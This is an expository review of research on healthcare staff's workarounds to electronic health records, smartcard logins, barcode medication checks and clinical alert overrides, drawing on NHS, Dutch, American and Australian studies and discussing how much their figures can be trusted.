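The closest look at workarounds within the programme came from a reanalysis of interviews from the hospital evaluation. In *A Qualitative Exploration of Workarounds Related to the Implementation of National Electronic Health Records*, Ser, Robertson and Sheikh (2014) searched 33 interview transcripts for workarounds, and then for possible reasons for them. The interviews were conducted between May 2009 and November 2010 at two London mental health hospitals that had installed RiO.

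Staff described four workarounds. They entered information hours or days after seeing the patient. Some doctors dictated their notes and left administrative staff to enter them. Staff put many entries in a general notes section because they did not know where else to put them or found the structure awkward. They realised that colleagues might not be able to find the information later. Some people worked in the system while a colleague was logged in, despite knowing that this was "totally illegal".

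Each of these practices still produces an electronic record, so a manager who counted entries would see little wrong, but the next clinician may open a record that is a day out of date or miss a warning filed in the wrong place. Staff also kept some information out of the system entirely. One social worker kept patients' most confidential disclosures in handwritten notes. A manager reported that some teams would not put their risk assessments on the system because it might be down when they needed them.

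Ser and colleagues sorted the possible causes into four groups and counted how often each came up.

| Group of causes | Mentions | What staff raised most often |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 81 | Unclear structure for entering data (16); design unsuited to mental health (12); inadequate for reporting (12) |
| Organisational | 31 | Poor or badly timed training (13); too few computers and other resources (10) |
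| Cultural | 19 | Limited computer skills (11); anxiety about or resistance to change (5) |
| Technical | 19 | System instability (10); slow computers (5) |

Operational causes, meaning a poor fit between the software and daily work, made up more than half of the 150 mentions. Staff thought the system was designed for patients who arrive, receive a diagnosis and treatment, and leave, but many of their patients needed support for years. A psychiatrist who treated older people could not delete irrelevant parts of a form, so a first assessment for mild memory problems included headings for murder and arson. Clinicians also entered some information late because they could not safely sit typing beside a severely disturbed patient, and better software would not remove that workaround.

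Anxiety about change or resistance to it accounted for 5 mentions, or about 3%. This figure counts mentions, so one talkative interviewee could add several, and it does not measure how many workarounds each cause produced. The original interviewers were asking about the new systems in general and may not have pursued the subject of workarounds. People explaining their own rule-breaking also have a reason to blame the software.

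The count also depends on how the researchers defined their categories. One community nurse spoke of "a lot of resistance to change" but connected it with colleagues' weak computer skills, which the researchers counted separately. If they had counted every cultural cause as resistance, the total would still have been only 19 mentions, or 13%. Sheikh and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion across all 12 sites. They found some evidence that age and computer skills explained the slow progress in a few instances, but not that these were a major cause.

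### How one hospital came to share its smartcards

Working under a colleague's log-in is better documented than the other workarounds because one hospital officially allowed it. Every user of the national systems had a personal smartcard and passcode, which confirmed their identity, determined which parts of a record they could see, and identified them in the audit trail, the log of who had opened what. In July 2006, NHS Connecting for Health had advised that sharing a card was misconduct and could lead to disciplinary action.

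In December 2006, South Warwickshire General Hospitals NHS Trust received a new patient administration system from CSC. Staff had to log in every time they used it, which took 60 to 90 seconds on average. A doctor who logged in 20 times in a shift would spend 20 to 30 minutes waiting. *South Warwickshire authorises shared smartcard use* (E-Health Insider, 2007) reports that the trust's board decided the login time was unacceptable in a busy emergency department and agreed to let clinicians in part of the department share smartcards.

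The arrangement covered just two computers, in a secure area that only the department's clinicians could reach. Everyone else in the trust still had to use their own card. The trust argued that the national policy on acceptable use allowed teams in emergency departments to work this way, and it promised to review the decision if log-ins became faster. Its acting IT director told the board that staff mostly used the two computers to look up test results, which did not require a smartcard, and that nobody had logged any incidents.

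In a statement on 1 February 2007, Connecting for Health said that individual trusts and hospitals were ultimately responsible for the security of patient information, and denied that South Warwickshire had compromised confidentiality. Hogge (2007), in *South Warwickshire clinicians sharing smart cards*, a post for the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, read this as a retreat from the earlier advice. The agency had also commissioned software upgrades to shorten the log-in.

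James Johnson, chairman of the British Medical Association, considered card-sharing "totally unacceptable" but called the policy of repeated log-ins that had led to it "preposterous", according to E-Health Insider's *BMA chair says smart card policy ‘preposterous’* (2007). He wanted a quicker form of personal identification, such as a device that staff could press against a reader.

Ministers took a similar position to Connecting for Health. In a parliamentary answer on 5 March 2007 (Hansard, *Medical Records*, 2007), the government left local NHS organisations to deal with card-sharing. It said it had no evidence that anyone was sharing cards outside teams that legitimately needed the record, but accepted that the practice could undermine the assurance of confidentiality.

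The government and the trust both relied on the absence of evidence of a problem, but card-sharing destroys much of that evidence. If five clinicians use one card, the audit trail contains only one name. An investigator could tell that somebody at that computer had opened a patient's record, but not who. The other four clinicians would also have the cardholder's access, and anything they entered would appear to be the cardholder's work. The trust limited these risks by controlling who could reach the computers, but a locked area only reduces the number of people who could have used the card.

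Staff in GP surgeries also shared cards. In November 2008, more than 300 GPs answered a survey by the medical magazine Pulse. *NHS staff regularly breach security rules, says survey* (Kirby, 2008) reported that one in six knew of staff sharing cards and one in 20 admitted sharing their own. A GP in Coventry said receptionists always shared because changing cards meant closing and restarting the medical software, which took several minutes. Connecting for Health responded that improper use should lead to disciplinary procedures. The survey's figures could be too high, because it probably attracted GPs with complaints about the system, or too low, because it asked them to admit to a disciplinary offence.

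Observation is firmer evidence that people shared smartcards, though it doesn't show how often. A researcher working with Sheikh and colleagues watched a student see a patient while the laptop was logged in with the smartcard of a professional who was out of the room.

### Resistance as professional judgement

Managers often had a simpler explanation, that staff disliked change. Many GPs avoided Choose and Book, the programme's online system for booking hospital outpatient appointments. Patients and GPs were supposed to use it to compare hospitals and pick one, and the government expected the resulting competition to raise standards. Managers at the primary care trusts, the local NHS bodies responsible for introducing the system, repeatedly blamed GPs' avoidance on Luddism and even "spite" over funding cuts. The usual remedies were training, payments for use and published league tables.

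In *Choose and Book*, Greenhalgh, Stones and Swinglehurst (2014) argued that this explanation misunderstood what GPs were objecting to. They drew on fieldwork in four practices between 2007 and 2010, including 25 consultations in which an observer heard the GP offer or discuss a referral. The practices reported sending 0%, 25%, 50–60% and 80–90% of their referrals through the system. The researchers never saw a GP use it during a consultation, even at the practice with the highest figure. Administrative staff made the bookings afterwards. A manager could not have told from the 80–90% figure that the conversation the system was designed for was not taking place.

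The argument draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea of an "expert system", a technical system that organises people's work from a distance through general rules and categories. Its built-in knowledge is supposed to apply everywhere, so it leaves little room for what people know about a particular case. General practice depends heavily on knowledge of particular cases. When the system's categories conflict with what GPs regard as good care, refusing to use it can be an exercise of professional judgement.

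The researchers found resistance to four things, including the policy of offering patients a choice of hospital. GPs believed that nearly all their patients wanted the local hospital, and some made the compulsory offer jokingly. One told a patient that the alternatives were a hospital 20 miles away "or Timbuktu". GPs still entered the code to show they had offered a choice, because the practice could earn money for it. One practice stopped using the system when the payments ended.

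GPs and their staff also resisted the software for practical reasons. A referral took about twice as long as one on paper, and the system often crashed or failed to find an appointment. All four practices kept their own lists of the referrals they had sent through it.

A third objection to Choose and Book was that it interfered with clinical decisions. One GP recommended to a patient the eye surgeon who was treating the GP for the same condition. The system could compare hospitals by distance and waiting time, but at the time it usually did not let a GP refer to a particular consultant. The only GP researchers saw attempt a referral gave up because the local service was not listed and it was unclear whether clinics elsewhere offered the right procedure.

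Finally, people disliked how Choose and Book changed their roles. GPs thought booking appointments was clerical work, and one complained that doctors were turning into "robotic automata". An administrator who valued knowing her patients retired early because of it. Another administrator, however, enjoyed mastering the system and was proud that her practice led the local table.

This account explains some things that a general dislike of change does not. GPs' complaints were specific, and several concerned faults that the researchers saw. Payments got the code entered in the record but did not produce the behaviour it was supposed to represent, much as a person can sign an approval without reading what they are approving. The programme's success with digital X-ray storage also supports this account.

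It is less convincing on other points. GPs in all four practices presumably held broadly similar professional values, yet use ranged from none to nearly total. Payments and one determined administrator seem to explain more of that variation than those values do. Resentment of clerical work may protect patients' time with their doctor, but it also protects the doctor's status, and an observer cannot easily separate the two. Two of the three researchers were doctors. The researchers also noted that no patient they encountered chose a hospital other than the local one, but this is weak support for the GPs' view because some GPs had presented the alternatives as absurd.

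For *Does Choose & Book fail to deliver the expected choice to patients?* (2008), Green, McDowall and Potts surveyed outpatients at one London hospital in the summer of 2006. Of the 47 who had come through Choose and Book, 15 remembered no choice of hospital and 31 remembered no choice of date. Only one reported the full offer of four hospitals with a choice of date and time. Of the 25 who had booked at the surgery, 20 remembered the GP making the booking, so either some GPs did use the system with patients or patients misremembered who had made the booking.

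If staff resist mainly because they dislike change, training and payments should work, and resistance should fade as people get used to the system. If they are defending good practice, resistance should last until the system changes. Both explanations can be true of different people in the same building, and neither applies to the clinician who left a Summary Care Record closed because a card reader was missing.

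### What interviews and early sites leave uncertain

No log would have revealed the social worker's handwritten notes, but other staff may have kept quiet about rules they had broken. In the hospital evaluation, managers and earlier interviewees recommended many of the participants, some people refused to be recorded, and political attention to the programme restricted access to others. Ser and colleagues worked from old transcripts, so they could not ask participants what they had meant. The studies do not show how common each workaround was, even in the hospitals studied.

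The choice of sites could bias the findings in either direction. The first hospitals received untested software and faced problems nobody had yet solved, which makes them look like a worst case. But they also tended to have strong leadership or a good record with IT, and they often received money and technical help that later hospitals were unlikely to get. The first areas to adopt the Summary Care Record were also chosen by competition, from 56 applicants. Sheikh and colleagues doubted that better software alone would make things much easier for later adopters, because they thought changing an organisation was harder than fixing a program.

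According to the system's log, use of the Summary Care Record rose slowly in one of the two early areas and fell back in the other, partly because staff moved premises and some lost their access for a time. A third area joined later, in the national roll-out, and its clinicians took up the record faster than those in either early area. Joining later may have made adoption easier, but the third area also had enthusiastic managers, few influential opponents and compatible software in almost every practice.

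Researchers had hardly any later experience with the detailed hospital records to examine. By December 2010, when every site should have had a system, only 78 of 377 had begun to install one.

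## Direct observation of workarounds in electronic records and medication systems

Outside the NHS programme, researchers have watched nurses' workarounds as they happened, often in hospitals where nurses scan barcodes to confirm that the right patient is getting the right drug. There the software checks the nurse, which is the reverse of clinician oversight of AI, but both depend on busy staff completing a checking step they can skip.

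### How a barcode check works

The purpose of barcode medication administration is to confirm five things: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, set out seven steps:

1. The nurse scans their own ID badge to log in.
2. They collect the drugs from the supply area.
3. They compare the label on each drug with the patient's electronic medication record, which lists what the doctor ordered.
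4. They scan the barcode on the drug.
5. They scan the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. They give the drug.
7. They record that the patient has had it.

If the drug does not match the order or the patient, the software sounds an alarm or displays a warning. The nurse can correct the mistake, for instance by fetching the right drug, or override the alert and enter a reason. The nurse can also use the override to give the drug when a barcode will not scan.

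Lichtner and Dowding explain in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration* that the system can prevent an error only if the nurse finishes the checks before giving the drug, and does so for one patient at a time. A later scan may reveal a mistake, but by then the patient has already taken the drug.

Scanning does catch mistakes. At four of the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied, 23,828 alerts in one year apparently led staff to change what they were about to do, or nearly four for every 1,000 times someone gave a drug or identified a patient. The evidence that barcodes reduce errors overall is less consistent. Van der Veen's *Information technology and medication safety* (2018) describes a review in which three studies found a significant fall in errors after hospitals introduced barcodes and one found a significant rise. Reasons for the errors included poor training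 and workarounds.

### Spare wristbands and empty packets

Koppel and colleagues studied workarounds between 2003 and 2006 at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and four hospitals on the East Coast. They combined several methods because each alone would have missed some workarounds. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the system, and joined an exercise in which staff listed ways the process could fail. They also analysed a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals, covering 307,698 drug administrations.

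They found 15 types of workaround. Seven skipped a step, such as scanning the patient or reading the label. In one, nurses did the steps in the wrong order, recording a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The other seven changed a step or added an unauthorised one.

In the best known of these workarounds, nurses printed spare copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them to doorframes, supply cupboards, clipboards and the scanner, or wore several around a sleeve. They could then complete the electronic record without going to the bedside to scan. Some nurses took a patient's drugs out of their packets, stuck the barcodes to a cart and scanned them all in one motion. If the patient could not take everything, the unlabelled drugs stayed on the cart, and more accumulated as it went from room to room.

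The researchers listed 31 probable causes, and many were mundane. Batteries died and wireless connections dropped. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Drug barcodes were smudged, torn or covered by a second label, sometimes a reminder to scan the barcode. Some computer carts did not fit through the door of the patient's room, so the nurse took the scanner in, left the screen in the corridor, and could not see any warning that this was the wrong patient.

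Hospital routines also created problems. A pharmacy might stock morphine in 10 mg syringes when the usual order was for much less, so the nurse had to override an overdose alarm or correct the record by hand every time. Twelve of the 31 causes of workarounds were organisational, and every type had at least one organisational and one technological cause.

Staff attitudes also contributed to workarounds. Some nurses avoided the system because they found it slow. Others stopped reading labels because they trusted the scanner to catch any mistake. Training nurses to rely on the scanner might reduce avoidance but lead more of them to skip the labels.

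Nurses overrode alerts for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and 4.2% of the patients. They attributed 60% of the patient overrides to a missing or unreadable wristband, which a hospital can fix. The reasons they entered for drugs were less useful, because 77% amounted to the barcode not scanning, with no indication of whether the label, the scanner or the nurse's technique was at fault.

Override counts are also a poor measure of workarounds. The logs record an override when a nurse bypasses the scan because a wristband is missing, but if the nurse scans a spare wristband instead, they show a perfect check. They therefore miss some of the practices that defeat the system most completely. Koppel and colleagues warned against reading the override figures as the frequency of workarounds, and they did not measure errors or harm. The nurses knew they were being watched as they gave medication,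 which probably made them more careful than usual.

### How often Dutch nurses departed from the procedure

In the Netherlands, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues later set out to count workarounds. Under their protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (2017), three pharmacy students would accompany nurses on medication rounds at four hospitals. To qualify, each student had to practise at another hospital, score at least eight out of ten in an exam and complete a week of trial observations. The students told the nurses they were monitoring how well the medication distribution system performed, so that the nurses would not change how they used the barcodes. After each round, the students compared their notes with the prescriptions and the ward's written procedures, and counted any departure from those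 procedures as a workaround.

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports workarounds in 3,633 of 5,793 drug administrations, or 62.7%. An earlier paper from the same study gives 66%. The team had assumed 8% when calculating how many observations they needed. Of the workarounds, 36% were procedural, such as scanning nothing at all. Another 28% involved the patient scan, often because the patient had no wristband. In 11%, nurses scanned drugs too early or for several patients together, or ignored an alert.

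The total depends heavily on each ward's rules. At one of the hospitals, the official procedure for a sleeping patient was to leave the drug at the bedside, record it as given and check at two in the morning. Koppel and colleagues counted recording a drug before the patient takes it as a workaround. Some hospitals officially attached the wristbands of short-stay surgical patients to the medication cart, much as the American nurses had done without permission. So the 62.7% measures how often nurses departed from local rules, and could include harmless departures while leaving out risky practices that a hospital had approved.

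Workload was the strongest predictor of workarounds. Nurses used them in 45% of administrations when a ward had five or fewer patients per nurse, and in 85% when it had six or more. After the researchers adjusted for the time of day, the ward, the type of drug and other factors, the odds of a workaround (the number of administrations with one divided by the number without) were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse. The share was also higher on evening rounds (94%) than on morning rounds (54%), and workarounds were somewhat more common with rarely used drugs and drugs that patients did not take by mouth. Experienced nurses did not differ clearly from new ones, which is a problem for hospitals that hope to prevent workarounds with induction training.

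The workload result needs some caution because the study included only four hospitals. Two averaged four and five patients per nurse, the other two averaged six and seven, and each used different software. The statistical model allowed for differences between wards, but with so few hospitals it is hard to separate the effect of workload from the effect of working in a particular hospital. The team also suggested that nurses took shortcuts on busy days. This fits the finding that workarounds were more likely on Mondays and Wednesdays than on quiet Sundays, but they were also more likely on Saturdays, and Tuesdays were not clearly different from Sundays.

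### Do workarounds cause medication errors?

Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues used the same observations to compare workarounds with medication errors in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018). Administrations with a workaround had about three times the odds of an error (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). As a hypothetical example, if nurses made an error in 5% of administrations without a workaround, this ratio would imply an error in about 14% of those with one.

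A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but workload could plausibly explain it. A nurse with too many patients may skip a scan and, separately, forget a dose. The protocol listed the factors the team planned to adjust for, including the hospital, the type of ward, the time of the round and the number of drugs per patient, but not the number of patients per nurse, which later turned out to predict workarounds best.

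Scanning is best at catching a wrong drug, dose or patient, but 78% of the errors were omissions, in which the patient did not get a prescribed drug. Only 8% were drugs nobody had ordered, and 6% were wrong doses. A nurse who forgets a dose has nothing to scan, so an observer could see both a missing scan and a missing drug even though the first did not cause the second. In other cases, a nurse who scanned properly might have noticed that a drug was still outstanding. Readers cannot tell from the published proportions how many omissions were of each kind.

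The protocol defined a workaround as a departure from the ward's procedures, but it also quoted a definition of medication error that includes departures from "standard hospital policy and procedures". If the observers had applied both definitions literally, some acts would have counted as both workarounds and errors, linking the two by definition. The team planned to identify errors by comparing what the patient received with the prescription, which should have kept the overlap small.

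Skipping the check probably still has some effect, since a nurse who does not scan cannot receive a warning, but observation cannot establish how large that effect is. Van der Veen and colleagues suggested trials in which pharmacy technicians would take over medication rounds on some wards. Those trials would show whether technicians make fewer errors, but they would not isolate the harm done by workarounds, because using technicians would also change the nurses' workload.

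### Paper notes, late entries and borrowed logins

Researchers have studied workarounds in electronic prescribing much less. *The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals' working practices* (Mohsin-Shaikh, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 25 hospital studies and found only two that explored workarounds. In one, the computer was often far from the patient, so doctors prescribed later from memory. If the doctor was busy, a nurse would start giving the drug on a spoken or handwritten order, then phone to remind the doctor to enter the order.

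*Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) is a broader review of 58 studies of nurses in acute hospitals. It found that nurses used paper lists and whiteboards when computers froze in areas without a wireless signal. Doctors at some hospitals wrote orders on paper for nurses to type in, and signed the electronic version later. Nurses also borrowed colleagues' access codes and posted them where others could see them, so the login problem that led South Warwickshire to share smartcards also occurred outside the NHS programme.

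Copied text can also defeat a barcode check, though less obviously. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes the first nurse its author watched using a new barcode system. The label on the drug was smudged, so the nurse copied and pasted the label from the prescribing system. The software then compared the doctor's order with a copy of that order, so the two would match whatever drug the nurse was holding.

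Some of these practices last for years. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, interviewed staff in the internal medicine and supporting departments of a large teaching hospital. They found three types of lasting workaround: entering data in ways the designers had not intended, carrying out steps in a different order, and working outside the system altogether. The second type was rare compared with the others. The researchers accepted that their list was probably incomplete, and one physician told them that much went on "behind the scenes which no one will find out about".

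Opinions differ on the overall effect of workarounds. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues, 2017) reports that workarounds in electronic records tend to look beneficial at first but may endanger patients and waste time. Cresswell and colleagues, as summarised by van der Veen and colleagues, found that workarounds in English hospitals with electronic prescribing could make work more efficient but also create new risks.

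### Breaking a rule to be a good nurse

Nurses often regard workarounds as part of good care. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025), in *I know I shouldn't but …*, studied six wards in two Australian hospitals with electronic medication systems. They mapped the official process at each hospital, and a researcher then observed nurses over 91 shifts, including nights and weekends, and noted where the nurses departed from it. Most of the 113 participants were nurses. The study is older than its publication date suggests, since its ethics reference numbers point to approval around 2010.

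The two hospitals differed in how they displayed overdue drugs. At the first, an alert appeared next to the patient's name in a list that colleagues could see, and a staffing book showed which nurse was responsible. Nurses there took the alert as a sign of personal failure and worried that others would think them lazy. At the second, the alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's chart, and a team shared the work. Nurses there mostly treated it as a reminder. One recorded workaround was to mark an overdue drug as "delayed", which made the alert disappear even though the patient still had not received the drug.

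Some nurses gave drugs early, before the system would accept an entry, and signed for them when they were due. The electronic record then showed that the dose had been given on time. The nurse had to tell colleagues informally that the drug had already been given, so that they would not give it again. Staff who ran the system told the researchers that they could see what the record contained but had to guess what had happened on the ward.

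For certain drugs, a second nurse had to check the details at the bedside and watch the patient receive the drug. Often the second nurse signed while the first was still preparing the drug, and never went to the bedside. Koppel and colleagues had found the same thing in American hospitals, where a second nurse sometimes confirmed a high-risk drug without looking at it. In both cases, nurses approved what they had not checked, in systems without AI. One Australian nurse saw a colleague's willingness to sign without watching as "a kind of validation". A nurse who insisted on checking properly might therefore seem to distrust her colleague.

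Nurses defended these practices mainly by saying that following the rules could harm patients. One argued that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous drug, patients would die waiting for the rest of their medication. The same nurse said that someone always went along for the more complex or dangerous drugs. Another left the computer outside the room of a patient with a resistant infection, because wheeling it in and out could spread the bacteria to other patients.

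Leaving the computer outside the room made it harder to check the drug against the record, so nurses added a second workaround that replaced the official check with their own. They printed the record and threw the copy away inside the room, or asked a colleague to stand at the door and read out the details.

The claim that full compliance is impossible fits the Dutch workload figures. Participants also described one ward with a reputation for avoiding workarounds, where nurses often worked through their breaks and stayed late. But nobody in the study timed a fully compliant round. Nurses are also not well placed to judge the risk of a workaround. Giving a drug to the wrong patient is rare, so a nurse can skip the wristband check a hundred times without incident and conclude that skipping it is safe. In two British studies covered by the 2013 review, health workers judged an improvisation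 acceptable if the patient did well. That standard makes it hard to learn from risky shortcuts that happen to end well.

Staff were also uneasy about workarounds and lowered their voices when discussing them. Several believed that managers expected them to break certain rules but would not support them if something went wrong. One nurse said in an interview that they never used workarounds, although the researcher had seen them do so. The same nurse later agreed in a group discussion that workarounds were a normal part of the job, a change of answer that a survey would have missed.

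### Why fixes on the spot hide faults from managers

The management researchers Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson studied what hospital nurses do when something they need is missing or broken. The 2013 review by Debono and colleagues draws on several of their papers, which distinguish two responses. In first-order problem solving, a nurse gets past the obstacle, for example by borrowing a drug from another ward. In second-order problem solving, the nurse also tries to fix the cause, so that the drug is there next time.

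Nurses mostly worked around problems without pursuing the cause. They had patients waiting, and their colleagues expected them to cope. "Working around problems is just part of my job," one told the researchers. Nurses also found it satisfying to fix things alone. When they did ask for help, they tended to go to someone they were friendly with rather than whoever could correct the fault, because they wanted to protect their reputation for competence. Tucker and Edmondson rejected the idea that these nurses were lazy or uncommitted. Nurses were more likely to pursue the cause when they felt safe to speak up and had managers who helped.

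As a result, a hospital's most capable nurses can do the most to hide its faults. Because the patient gets the drug and the record looks complete, the manager responsible for the pharmacy, the scanners or the software has no reason to change anything. The next nurse then has to work around the same fault, and the hospital pays for the time each workaround takes.

Koppel and colleagues' experience suggests that this explanation is incomplete. They described workarounds and their causes as "neither rare nor secret". Staff often reported them, hospital committees routinely discussed them, and suppliers knew about many of them. Some reports led to action. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines, and the suppliers changed hardware and software after hearing some of the findings. Managers in those hospitals knew about the workarounds but lacked a reliable count of them or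 a single person responsible for the whole system. The Australian nurses' complaint that managers turned a blind eye suggests that some faults may also stay hidden because it suits the organisation not to ask about them.

### Telling harmful workarounds from protective ones

The same workaround can protect one patient and endanger another, or protect a patient from one risk and expose them to another. The last two examples in the table come from the same electronic prescribing system, which the 2013 review describes.

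| Workaround | What it can protect | What it can put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a spare wristband | A sleeping patient's rest; the nurse's time | The check that this is the right patient |
| Leaving the computer outside an isolation room | Other patients, from infection | The comparison of drug and record at the bedside |
| Giving a drug before the doctor enters the order | A patient who needs it quickly | The software's check of the order |
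| Giving a drug early and signing later | The patient, from a late dose | Accurate timing; a colleague may give it again |
| Stamping STOP on a paper chart because start and stop orders look alike on screen | The patient, from a drug the doctor has stopped | Little, if everyone reads the paper chart |
| Writing new dose times on paper because the system blocks nurses from changing them | The nurse's ability to follow the new schedule | Anyone who relies on the electronic times |

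Researchers have tried several ways of sorting workarounds. Koppel and colleagues identified which of the five confirmations each workaround could undermine. Their list covers possible errors but not how often they occur. The Dutch odds ratio is based on actual errors, but it combines all kinds of workarounds, so using a spare wristband counts the same as making a sensible adjustment.

The reason for a workaround may be a better guide to its effect on patients. According to the 2025 study by Debono and colleagues, Tucker and others found in 2020 that workarounds to get past an operational failure could lead to better patient outcomes, while those used to avoid a process were associated with worse ones. But the same act can have either motive. The log will be the same whether a nurse scans a spare wristband because the patient has chewed the real one or because the patient's room is a long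 walk away.

Boonstra and colleagues intended their three types to help managers decide which practices to discourage and which to make official. Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022), in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, reviewed studies from 2010 to 2021 to refine a framework for similar analysis. These schemes give structure to the analysis, but people still have to judge whether a workaround is harmful.

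The 2013 review found one study in which nurses who did not check a patient's identity were significantly more likely to make an error with an intravenous drug. It found no studies that measured a safety benefit from workarounds, although several suggested one. The evidence that workarounds protect patients therefore comes largely from nurses' accounts and from examples where the benefit is obvious, such as the STOP stamp. This may partly reflect what researchers chose to measure, because errors that happen are much easier to count than errors that a workaround prevented.

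Workarounds can be assessed by whether anything replaces the check that the nurse has skipped. A colleague reading the record aloud from the doorway preserves most of the check, but scanning a barcode on the nurse's own sleeve removes it entirely, because that barcode will match the record whichever patient is in the bed.

Debono and colleagues proposed in 2025 that hospitals sort their rules by colour. Nurses could work around a green rule when doing so helped the patient, would need a senior colleague's guidance for an orange one, and could never work around a red one. They did not test the idea, and it would require hospitals to admit in writing that staff may break some rules. They also argued for dropping rules that do little for safety. Their main example was the double check at the bedside, which recent research found has minimal benefit unless the second nurse checks independently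 of the first.

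## Override logs and trials of clinical alerts

Most of the numbers on how clinicians respond to computer advice come from logs, which cover far more staff than an observer could follow.

### What a log entry leaves out

In an invented example, a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. The log shows that an interaction alert appeared at 9:14:02, and that the doctor pressed "override" at 9:14:04 and chose "will monitor" from a menu of reasons. The two-second gap doesn't show whether the doctor had already weighed the risk of bleeding and recognised the alert at a glance, or dismissed it without reading it. Only the patient's notes could show whether anyone did the monitoring.

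Override logs often lack a reason. At two Saudi hospitals, prescribers overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts and recorded no reason for 37.7%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Inpatient orders there set off 323 alerts for every 100 drugs.

Observing prescribers at work gives more context than override logs do, but covers far fewer alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards at an English hospital and interviewed them afterwards. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

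### Override rates in the systematic reviews

Papers on the subject usually cite the finding that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, which comes from a review of 23 studies by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Some papers cite an older range of 49% to 96%, from a review of 17 papers by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*. The similarity of the two ranges is weak evidence that override rates didn't change between the reviews, because both reviews include some of the same early studies.

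The low end of the newer range, 46.2%, is doubtful. Poly and colleagues attribute it to a 2018 study by Nanji and colleagues, but they also list that study's override rates as 81.9% for allergy alerts, 68.2% for drug interactions and 51.9% for duplicate drugs. All three are above 46.2%, so that figure can be the study's average only if clinicians overrode its other types of alert much less often. However, another study in the review reported a similarly low rate, 46%, for allergy alerts for hospital inpatients.

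The range covers averages from very different systems. One hospital's software may warn only about dangerous drug combinations, while another's also warns when a doctor orders a drug not on the hospital's preferred list.

### Whether the overrides were right

Reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, judge an override by comparing the patient's notes with criteria based on guidelines. Fifteen of the 23 studies reported the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate, which ranged from 29.4% to 100% and varied by type of alert.

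| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

In one study of intensive care, clinicians overrode 96.8% of dose alerts and 97.1% of kidney alerts. Reviewers judged 87.5% of the kidney overrides they examined appropriate, but only 43.9% of the dose overrides. A manager looking only at the override log would not have seen this difference.

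Clinicians at the single teaching hospital studied by Nanji and colleagues overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on the US agency's patient safety site. Reviewers agreed with 98% of the overrides for duplicate drugs, 96.5% for allergies and 62% for drug interactions. Most overrides of warnings about kidney function or age were inappropriate. AHRQ PSNet cautions that the hospital's software was old and built in-house, so the results may not apply to the commercial record systems that most hospitals now use. The results for kidney alerts support this caution, since overriding them was mostly wrong at this hospital but mostly right in the intensive care study.

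*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides of drug interaction alerts from each of the 62 primary care prescribers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts. About a fifth of the rest put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to certain drug combinations.

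*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of these kidney alerts, and that only 29.4% of the 289 overrides reviewers checked were appropriate. Forty of the 584 prescribers triggered almost half the alerts and overrode 90.5% of the ones they received, compared with an average of 70% for the others. Alert fatigue could explain this pattern, but so could having many patients with stable kidney disease. The prescribers who overrode less often were right only slightly more often.

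The problem is sometimes an irrelevant alert rather than the clinician's response to it. Reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. The study covered 20 drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share for all alerts was probably higher.

Reviewers in these studies mostly agreed, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that people can apply the same criteria consistently, though the criteria may still be too strict or too lenient. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients. Poly and colleagues list adverse drug events as more common after inappropriate overrides in all five, but van der Sijs and colleagues had pointed out that harm following an override is not always preventable.

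### Positive predictive value and the Epic Sepsis Model

Many correct overrides result from a low positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. PPV depends on sensitivity (the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags), specificity (the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag), and prevalence (the share of all patients who have it).

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

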